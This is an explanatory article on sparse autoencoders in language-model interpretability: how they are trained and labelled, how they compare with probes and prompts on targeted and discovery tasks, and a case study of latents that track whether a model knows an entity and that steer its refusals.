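# Sparse autoencoders for discovery and for targeted tasks: what they find, where labelled data does better, and their limits in generalisation and unlearning

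## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its output is read

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. Each snapshot of that activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE re-expresses it as a combination of a few units out of thousands or millions. Many of these units are active only on text of one recognisable kind, such as Arabic script or citations in scientific papers, even though nobody supplied these categories during training. SAEs have therefore become a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs.

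Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) descend from sparse coding, a line of work in neuroscience and signal processing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that in the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex. Researchers applied SAEs to small language models in 2023 and to very large ones, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2024. Opinion has since divided on how useful they are, largely according to the task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are strong at finding concepts nobody had specified and weaker when someone names the concept beforehand.

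### Activations, the residual stream and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a series of vectors for each one. The values computed inside the network are called activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's initial vector, and each layer adds to it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the attention part, which moves information between token positions, produces h′ = h + Attn(h). The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, then produces h′ + MLP(h′), and that sum enters the next layer. Real models also rescale the vector at several points, which these equations omit. In GPT-3, the residual stream has 12,288 numbers at each position. An SAE usually works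 on the residual stream at one chosen layer.

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents each concept as a direction in activation space but has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

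When the directions of two concepts overlap, a measurement of one can pick up the other. Suppose three concepts in a two-dimensional space have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If only the third is present, at strength 1, the activation is (0.8, 0.6), and measuring along the first direction gives 0.8, as though the first concept were there too. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly, and the false readings stay small as long as few concepts are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that as inputs became sparser, small trained networks stored more concepts than they had dimensions, with some interference between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that concepts can share dimensions if they are rare enough and some interference is acceptable, and that the most important concepts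 tend to get directions with less interference.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, since such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also point out that methods like SAEs can return interpretable units where there is no superposition.

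### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, with shorter symbols, the two steps are:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The code z has n numbers, where n is several times d or much larger. The encoder matrix E has n rows and d columns, and the decoder matrix D has d rows and n columns. The vectors a and b are constant offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets the values of E, D, a and b.

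Each entry zᵢ of the code is one latent (many papers write "feature"), and a latent is active on an input when its entry is above zero. The i-th column of D, written dᵢ, is the direction that belongs to latent i, and the n directions together form the dictionary. Written out, the decoder is a weighted sum:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training lowers the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

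L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, in which ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the entries of z (none of them is negative), and λ is a positive number, chosen by the researcher, that sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Without the penalty, an SAE with many more latents than dimensions could copy its input and reveal nothing. Ideally the penalty would use the number of active latents, the L0 norm, but that count changes in jumps and gives training no useful gradient, so the L1 norm is used instead. The loss doesn't measure meaning, so any match between a latent and a human concept is a by-product of accuracy and sparsity.

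### A worked example

With the three directions from above, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), as the dictionary and b set to zero, more than one code can rebuild the activation x = (2.4, 1.8) exactly. The code (2.4, 1.8, 0) does, because 2.4 × (1, 0) + 1.8 × (0, 1) = (2.4, 1.8), and so does (0, 0, 3), because 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.4, 1.8). Both have zero reconstruction error, but the sparsity penalty is 4.2λ for the first and 3λ for the second. Every code of the form (2.4 − 0.8t, 1.8 − 0.6t, t), with t between 0 and 3, is also exact and has a penalty of (4.2 − 0.4t)λ. The penalty is therefore lowest at t = 3, so it selects the code in which only the third latent is active.

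This depends on all directions having the same length. If the third is stretched to (8, 6), the code (0, 0, 0.3) rebuilds the activation with an L1 norm of 0.3, which lowers the penalty without making the code sparser. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, follow earlier work in holding every direction to length one for this reason. They also describe shrinkage, a bias from the L1 penalty that makes an SAE systematically understate how strongly its latents are active. If only the third latent is in use, at value v, the loss is (3 − v)² + λv, which is smallest at v = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best value is 2.9, while the true value is 3.

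Newer designs avoid this by changing how the encoder makes latents inactive. Suppose the rows of E equal the three directions and a is zero. The encoder then returns the overlaps (2.4, 1.8, 3), and the decoder adds up all three and arrives at (4.8, 3.6), twice the activation. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

With k = 1, the code is (0, 0, 3) and the reconstruction is exact. Since k fixes the number of active latents directly, the loss needs only its first term, ‖x − x̂‖². Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of this type with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposes the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. A transcoder also has a sparse code in the middle,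 but it predicts a component's output from that component's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation.

### How a latent gets its description

Training an SAE produces directions and numbers, but no description of what each latent responds to. To find out, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the SAE, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they share. With millions of latents, people can't do this by hand, so a second language model looks for what the passages share.

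Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used pipeline for labelling latents. They recorded the activity of every latent over 10 million tokens of general text. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent was active. They emphasised the active tokens, listed how strongly the latent was active on each, and asked the model for a short description. For a latent whose passages included "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", the model described prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million latents with these settings would cost about $200.

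The label depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples gives concise labels that miss much of what the latent responds to, while using examples from the whole range of activation strengths sometimes gives labels too broad to be meaningful. Some latents can't be described well by their inputs. One latent in their study had no simple pattern in the texts that activated it, but increasing its activation made the model produce words related to reputation, an effect that was easy to describe.

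A label is a guess, so the pipeline tests it on other passages. In simulation scoring, a language model given only the label predicts how strongly the latent is active on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection scoring, the model has the easier task of judging whether the latent is active anywhere in a given passage. In fuzzing scoring, the model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

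An inaccurate label can easily get a high score. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well, although it wrongly covers every other use of the word. The remedy is to test labels on near misses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a current protocol in which labels are written from one set of articles and tested on another. The protocol also includes harder negatives, which are passages where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active.

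Even so, the scores are unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label together affected the scores more than the SAE's design did. This held for every type of score and in both models they tested. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Averages over many latents were stable, which hid the variation in individual scores. The ten best-scoring latents in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in the next. This is a reason for caution when picking out a single latent because its label scored well.

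*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a different weakness in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled latents. For 500 latents of GPT-2 small, a rule that ignores the label and only counts the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. The stored tests do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code. There is little sign that the language models used cues of this kind, since they rarely followed the marks in the few cases where the marks' position suggested the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 cannot count as evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better on the same passages.

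### Why there is no list of true concepts

Researchers depend more on labels and scores because they have no list of the concepts a model really uses to compare with an SAE's latents. Nobody wrote those concepts into the model, and Barez and colleagues note that a network may represent reusable pieces of information for which people have no word.

Even if activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions, an SAE may not recover those directions. Classical results guarantee recovery, apart from order and scale, when the directions are close to perpendicular. When they overlap heavily, several sparse codes can produce the same activation, and Barez and colleagues think heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in language models. Suppose the three directions in the worked example stood for "French", "law" and "French law". An activation that the model had put together from "French" at 2.4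 and "law" at 1.8 would still receive the code (0, 0, 3), because that code has a lower sparsity penalty. The code is therefore only a hint about how the model produced the activation. Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one workable decomposition among several, especially since a second training run from a different random start can produce a substantially different one.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without revealing any structure in them. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, one active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly if its directions were spread densely through the space. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They check whether some latent tracks a concept they expect to find, or they intervene on a latent to test whether removing it removes the concept from the model's output, whether activating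 it alone produces the concept, and whether anything else changes.

### Probes, AUROC, steering and clamping

A linear probe is the usual tool for detecting a concept that one can name. It is trained on the model's activations for labelled examples, some with the concept and some without. Training finds an offset c and a vector w, with one weight for each dimension of the activation x, so that w·x + c is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. Logistic regression is the most common way to fit the weights. A probe that uses every dimension is called dense.

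A k-sparse probe is the same kind of classifier, but its input is k latents from the SAE's code z instead of x. The researcher first picks the k latents that best separate the labelled examples. With k = 1, the probe tests whether any single latent represents the concept. Gao and colleagues ran this test on 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as sentiment and language identification, by fitting a one-latent probe to every latent in turn and keeping the best. They concede that the test assumes people can guess which concepts are natural to a model. A probe with a small k is easy to inspect because each latent comes with a description, but it loses any information in the other latents.

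Both kinds of probe output a score, and the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off between "yes" and "no", so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise at a given cut-off. When the concept is rare, false alarms can outnumber hits even if the AUROC is high.

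Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest form adds a direction v, multiplied by a strength s, to the residual stream activation x, giving x + sv. The direction can come from labelled examples or from an SAE's dictionary. Anthropic's researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, and when they raised its activation, the chatbot mentioned the bridge whatever the question.

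Clamping sets a latent to a fixed value f wherever it is active. One common form replaces x with x + (f − zᵢ)dᵢ, which changes the activation only along that latent's direction and keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the worked example, clamping the third latent from 3 to 0 turns (2.4, 1.8) into (0, 0). Clamping it to −3 gives (−2.4, −1.8), which points away from the concept. Negative values are often used to suppress a concept, but they push the model into states that ordinary text may never produce.

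### Why a result needs a strong simple alternative beside it

A high AUROC for a detector built on SAE latents shows that the concept is easy to detect in that dataset. Finding out whether the SAE helped requires a comparison with a method that doesn't use one. For example, if the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 and counting a few telltale words also reaches 0.95, the SAE has not improved detection.

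There is also reason to expect SAEs to do worse in this comparison. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot hold more information about a concept than the activation does. Peng and colleagues suspect that the information lost in this step explains why SAEs tend to do worse at detection. A dense probe can use all the information in the activation. An SAE can do better only if its latents make the concept easier to find, for instance when labelled examples are few, or easier for a person to check.

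A method can look much better than it is when compared with a weak alternative. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when those activations were set to zero. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any substitute does well by comparison. By a stricter measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. For detecting a named concept, the strict comparison is with a dense probe trained on the same labelled examples, or with a language model asked whether the concept is present. For steering, it is with a prompt that tells the model what to do.

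## Choosing a method when the concept is known and when it is not

SAEs have mostly done worse than other methods at detecting or steering a named concept, yet other researchers keep finding uses for them. Peng and colleagues offered an explanation in June 2025 and revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They distinguish targeted tasks, where the concept is an input, from discovery tasks, where it is an output. In a targeted task, a researcher might want to know whether a text mentions dogs, or want a chatbot to flatter its users less. In a discovery task, the researcher might ask which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. The failures they reviewed came from targeted tasks, and the successes came from discovery tasks.

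A concept can be unknown in their sense even if everybody understands it. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprise in a headline predicts clicks.

The proposed explanation for SAEs' weaker results in detection is that they lose information. In steering, prompts do well because developers fine-tune language models to follow instructions, and mentioning a given subject is an easy instruction to follow. But probes and prompts both need a concept to start from. A probe trained to predict clicks finds a direction in activation space but doesn't describe what that direction represents. An SAE gives researchers thousands of candidate concepts, from which they can pick those that correlate with clicks. Concept bottleneck models, which are networks whose units also stand for nameable concepts, don't help find unknown concepts because someone has to choose the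 concepts before training.

Errors also do less damage in discovery. Suppose a latent is active on 60% of the headlines that express surprise and on no others. It would miss 40% of them as a detector of surprise, but in a search for what attracts clicks, it may still correlate with clicks well enough to be noticed. Once someone has named the concept, a person or a language model can label every headline for surprise and measure the correlation again without the SAE. Peng and colleagues added this advice in the 2026 version.

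Peng and colleagues have also softened their position. They dropped the words "Not Act on Known Concepts" from the end of the first version's title. They now say that SAEs may be useful for known concepts too, and they cite newer results in which SAEs compare better with other methods, especially on cost. They also discuss readers who accept the distinction between discovery and targeted tasks but think the most important problems, such as steering a model's behaviour, are targeted. For those readers, success in discovery is little reason to put more work into SAEs. Peng and colleagues respond with a list of open discovery questions from several fields, such as what information from court hearings judges use when they decide on bail.

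One weakness of the argument is that they drew the distinction between known and unknown concepts from a small number of papers, after seeing the results for both, so it was bound to fit those papers. Their reasons for the distinction can be examined separately.

### Lost information and detection

Because the code holds no more information than the activation, the best possible detector that reads the activation is at least as good as the best possible one that reads the code. This need not be true of linear probes, which can use information only if it lies along a direction.

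An SAE's code can contain less information than the original activation and still be a much better input for a linear probe. Suppose the activation is a single number x, and a concept is present whenever x is above 1 or below −1. An SAE with the latents z₁ = ReLU(x − 1) and z₂ = ReLU(−x − 1) gives the same code for every x from −1 to 1, so it loses the differences between those values. But z₁ + z₂ is above zero exactly when the concept is present, so a linear probe on the code can detect the concept without error. The score of a linear probe on x can only rise with x or fall with x, so it ranks the positives at one end below all the negatives. If there are equally many positives at each end, its AUROC is 0.5. We would need experiments to find out whether many real concepts are laid out this way.

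Discarding information could also help a probe on new data. A probe uses whatever separates its labelled examples, including accidents of data collection. If the harmful prompts in a training set happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a dense probe can learn to measure length, while a probe limited to a few latents for danger and violence could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, hoped for this benefit when they built detectors of harmful intent in user prompts. The dense probes were nearly perfect even on prompts unlike the training data, and the sparse SAE probes did distinctly worse. Afterwards, the team was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on new data. Results like this one are therefore a stronger reason to prefer probes in targeted tasks than the argument that SAEs discard information,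 though results on other concepts could differ.

### Discovery needs comparisons too

Candidate concepts can also come from methods other than SAEs. A researcher can show a language model a sample of popular and unpopular headlines and ask what distinguishes them. Counting words and short phrases takes less compute, and a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, can also produce candidates. Peng and colleagues report that an SAE-based method for generating hypotheses did better than all of these.

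Other comparisons have been closer. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found SAEs promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor data, but then got similar results with simple methods that used no SAE. Smith and colleagues describe one of these methods, which runs an ordinary linear probe over general text and collects the highest-scoring passages. Reading those passages may reveal what the probe has actually learned. A probe can therefore help people find a concept they had not named in advance, though it gives them one lead at a time rather than the long list an SAE provides.

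The later check makes errors less harmful in discovery because it can remove false candidates, but it can't supply a concept that the SAE missed. If no latent tracks the concept, or if the latent's label is too vague to attract attention, the concept never becomes a candidate to check.

Testing a long list of concepts also produces false candidates by chance. If a researcher tests 1,000 concepts that have nothing to do with clicks and accepts every result significant at the 5% level, about 50 will pass. The check therefore needs headlines that were not used in the search and a significance threshold adjusted for the number of candidates tested.

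Relabelling text can show that a concept occurs in it, but the model may not use that concept. A claim about the model's inner workings therefore requires intervening on the latent to test whether the model uses the concept.

### A known concept that no data isolates

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, has described tasks that fit neither case well, in which the researcher knows the concept but has no data that separates it from another one. Suppose a person trains a model by approving answers they believe are correct. The model might learn to give the answer it thinks is correct, or the answer it thinks the person believes. These answers are the same whenever the person is right and the model knows it, so those examples can't show which one the model has learned to give. Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated,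 and thinks most of the value lies in cases like this one.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a method for such cases, called SHIFT. It needs a classifier built on a language model, the classifier's labelled training data, and SAEs for the model's components. SHIFT first uses gradients to estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's output. A person then inspects the most influential latents and judges which are irrelevant to the intended task. SHIFT sets those latents to zero while the classifier runs. The classifier can then be trained further on the same data with those latents switched off.

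SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, with the task of telling nurses from professors. The training biographies were selected so that gender predicted profession perfectly, so the labels fit a gender detector just as well as a profession detector. The classifier was a linear probe on the fourth layer of the small model Pythia-70M, with activations averaged over all the tokens of a biography. On balanced test data it was right 63% of the time, while a probe trained on balanced data reached 93%. Switching off 55 latents raised the first probe's accuracy to 88.5%, and further training, still without balanced data, raised it to 93%.

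A later online post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, describes a much simpler way to de-bias the probe. Its author deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a probe on the same lopsided selection. At the model's first layer, this probe reached 93.7% accuracy, and 89.2% in the worst of the four groups (male and female nurses, male and female professors). At the fourth layer, where SHIFT had worked, deletion gave only 86.5%, so it was not better everywhere. Still, its results show that the task hardly requires finding a concept of gender inside a model.

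The post also gives evidence of what SHIFT removed. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE placed right after the embedding, which gives each token its initial vector. The model hasn't combined any words at that point, so these latents can respond only to single tokens. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, close to the 88.5% and 76% from switching off all 55. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% in the worst group. Much of SHIFT's success here may therefore have come from deleting gendered words in a more laborious way. If so, it might fail wherever deleting words fails.

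Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He still argued that SHIFT can remove a known spurious cue without labelled examples that isolate it. Deleting words doesn't need such examples either, but it only works for cues that particular words reveal. Deleting words would not remove a model's tendency to repeat what its graders believe, for example. SHIFT might also expose a cue that nobody suspected, since a person reads through the latents. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) emphasised this, though Marks has since said he isn't sure that interpretability is useful for finding spurious correlations.

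Another participant in the discussion doubted that the case would come up much in practice, because people could create the missing data with about as much effort as interpretability requires. This is plainly right for Bias in Bios, where a few hundred biographies of male nurses and female professors would probably be enough. It also addresses part of the problem with graders, since researchers could collect questions to which they know the answers and which they know graders tend to get wrong. The objection fails where nobody can tell when the graders are wrong, but there it is also hard to confirm that SHIFT has removed the right latents, because that would require the same missing data. The post on Bias in Bios suggests a more convincing test, using SHIFT to improve a deception detector.

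### Google DeepMind's decision and what followed

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic SAE research a lower priority. They called their own result on harmful intent disheartening but said that it would not have been enough by itself to prompt the decision. Other groups had also reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. The few successes with a clear comparison mostly involved narrow settings and simple concepts, such as whether text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). An SAE can probably capture such concepts easily.

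SAEs also had faults that the team doubted anyone could fully fix. In absorption, a latent for a general concept stays inactive on certain cases because a more specific latent covers them. Latents also have poor sensitivity, which means they often stay inactive on inputs that match their labels. The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, a prospect it considered the best justification for the field's large investment in them.

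The team still saw uses for SAEs. It was most hopeful about using them to explore unexplained failures in models, and had found them helpful for noticing spurious correlations in its own datasets. It also saw some promise in auditing models, generating hypotheses about labelled texts and unlearning in image generators. Most of these uses are discovery, which fits the later argument by Peng and colleagues, but removing a concept from an image generator is a targeted task. The team encouraged work on why SAEs fail and on ways to train them with less compute, and said it might return to SAEs if someone made real progress on their main faults.

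Marks thought the experiment on harmful intent gave little evidence about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise much better than a dense one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He would rather have tested detectors in which a person chooses which latents to allow or exclude, as in SHIFT. He pointed out that a linear probe used only as a classifier involves no interpretation, so when such a probe does better, he thought people should lower their expectations of interpretability in general as well as of SAEs.

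The team went on to release Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. It contains SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 language models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they built it in response to a surge of work that used SAEs to study how models produce complex behaviour. They also changed the training to try to reduce some known faults. They discouraged latents that are active on a large share of all tokens, and they used the Matryoshka loss, which reduces absorption by making smaller subsets of the dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own.

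In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind repeated that basic SAE research was still a lower priority and said it hoped others would find the tools useful. In the same month, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, two members of the team, co-authored an SAE toolkit for data analysis, which Peng and colleagues cite as an example of discovery.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down what the finished work should deliver. If it is a verdict on a concept that already has a name, or a change in how a model handles that concept, the task is targeted. If it is the name of a concept, the task is discovery.

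2. For a targeted task, find out what can be labelled. Given examples with the concept and similar examples without it, start with a dense probe for detection. For steering, start with a prompt. If the concept always comes together with something else in the data, collect or write examples that separate the two, or delete the words that give the unwanted cue away. SHIFT is worth trying when neither is possible, but its record so far rests largely on easy cases.

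3. For a discovery task, work out what an SAE would cost. Gemma 3 users can download one. Training one for another large model can be expensive: Endigest, a site that summarises technical blogs automatically, gives about 110 petabytes as the data stored for Gemma Scope 2. Labelling the latents is cheap by comparison. If the question is about a set of texts and not about a particular model, Smith and colleagues note that any model with a ready-made SAE can be used to examine them. In either case, run a cheap alternative on the same data, such as asking a language model to compare two samples.

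4. Choose the check before looking at any results. For a pattern in texts, label fresh texts for the named concept without using the SAE. For a claim about how a model works, change the latent's activity and measure what happens to the output. For a detector, use examples from a different source than the training data, and count the false alarms at the cut-off that people will actually use.

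## Finding how a model recognises entities it knows

A language model asked for the birth date of an obscure basketball player may say that it has no information, or it may make up a date. Making up a date is a form of hallucination, which means producing fluent text that is false or unsupported. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to search for what inside a model separates the names it can recall facts about from the names it can't. They found latents that do this across players, films, songs and cities, and showed that steering with them changes whether the model answers. The study falls between discovery and targeted tasks, because the latents came from training without labels but finding the relevant ones required a constructed dataset.

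### Choosing the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took their entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their 2024 preprint, *Do I Know This Entity?*, lists about 7,500 to 10,900 entities of each type, with attributes such as a film's director or a city's country. The researchers turned these into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, complete them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

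The labels therefore describe what one particular model can recall, which is not quite the same as how famous an entity is. The researchers acknowledge that the labels contain errors. A model can correctly guess some attributes of a city it has learned nothing about, or have learned a lot about a player and still miss the few facts in the test.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of both models. Its makers had trained them on the base models, the versions that exist before fine-tuning for chat. Ferrando and colleagues recorded which latents were active at the last token of each entity's name, and gave every latent a separation score:

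s(unknown) = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. A latent that is active on 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 as an unknown-entity latent and −0.6 as a known-entity latent.

The researchers calculated the score separately for the four entity types and kept the lowest, because a high average could hide low scores on some types. Under this rule, a latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 ranks below one that scores 0.5 on every type. Across all layers, they picked the latent with the highest minimum for known entities and the one with the highest minimum for unknown entities. They excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens from general text, since those respond to much besides names.

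In the smaller Gemma model, the best scores rose over the early layers and levelled off around layer 9 of 26. The highest-scoring known-entity latent is in layer 13 and the highest-scoring unknown-entity latent is in layer 15. The first is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", the second on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the probability of the token was never above 0.07 in the two Gemma models or in Llama 3.1 8B, on which the researchers repeated much of the work. This is evidence that the latents don't just track how predictable a token is, which was a possibility because famous names are easier to complete.

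The latents are far from perfect detectors. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the smaller Gemma model's unknown-entity latent was active 53% of the time and its known-entity latent 6% of the time. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) later tested the same two latents on 800 held-out entities and measured AUROCs of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent.

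### Steering refusals and invented answers

For the causal tests, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions it can't answer. For each entity type, they asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by matching stock phrases. To steer the model, they added the latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The steering strength was between 400 and 550, roughly twice the length of the residual stream vector.

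Steering with the unknown-entity latent brought refusals in the smaller model to almost 100% for all four entity types. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered them slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama, where the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals at all.

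The evidence that steering makes Gemma refuse questions about entities it knows consists mostly of examples. The model normally answers that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the unknown-entity latent strengthened, it replied that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. It normally declines to give a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with the known-entity latent strengthened, it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. For Llama, the researchers did count refusals on 100 questions about known entities, and steering increased them.

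The model's replies depend heavily on the strength. In one series about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma, the model still gave Germany as his birthplace at strength 100 and declined to answer at 200, 300 and 400. At 500 it described him as a soccer player, and from 700 upwards most of its replies began with stray characters.

Perhaps the most interesting result is that latents from the base model affect refusals in the chat model. Fine-tuning encourages the model to refuse when it lacks knowledge, and the SAEs had never been exposed to this behaviour. The researchers take the result as evidence that fine-tuning linked a new behaviour to a distinction the base model already made.

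When Gemma retrieves a fact, certain attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) carry attributes from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. From the name "Kawhi Leonard", one such head carries information that favours words like "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it.

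To check whether any large intervention would have the same effect, the researchers compared each latent with ten random latents from the same layer. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than the random ones in all 10 comparisons for each Gemma model and 7 of 10 for Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than the random ones in 9 of 10 comparisons for the smaller Gemma model and all 10 for Llama, but in only 1 of 10 for the larger Gemma model. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent did so in 9 of 10.

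### Predicting wrong answers

A model can also answer a question about an entity incorrectly instead of refusing. Ferrando and colleagues ran a second search, this time for latents that signal an upcoming error in Gemma 2B IT, an older chat model. They excluded the questions it refused and read the latents at one of the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. They then compared the latents' average activity before right and wrong answers using a t-statistic, which scales the difference between two averages by the variation within each group. As before, they ranked latents by their worst result across entity types.

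The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". The researchers left out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

It is hard to tell from the AUROC alone whether this latent reflects the model's uncertainty or just the difficulty of the question. For example, a film's genre may be easier to get right than its running time, so a latent that tracked which attribute the question asks about could predict errors. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, controlled for this on other models by training classifiers only on features of the question, including its topic and expected difficulty. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the activations predicted correct answers just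 2.4 percentage points better than the best of these classifiers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe did 21 to 25 points better on two public sets of trivia questions. So some models do contain information about their own errors beyond what these question features provide, but this has to be shown for each model.

### What the labels contributed

The SAEs were trained without reference to entities, knowledge or refusal. The researchers added labels afterwards. They chose four entity types, divided the entities according to the model's own answers, and ranked every latent by how well it reproduced that division. This search closely resembles fitting a probe to each latent in turn and keeping the best. Under Peng and colleagues' definition, the concept "an entity this model knows" was an input.

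The split did not imply that one latent would work for both songs and cities, or that strengthening that latent would make a differently trained model refuse. The error latent is closer to discovery, because the researchers found it using labels for right and wrong answers, and learned that it responds to undisclosed information only from the texts that activate it.

### The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku

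In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism without splitting entities into known and unknown. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several later layers, and traced which latents raised or lowered others as the model produced a single word of its answer. Peng and colleagues list one of the resulting concepts, "Can't answer", among their examples of discovery.

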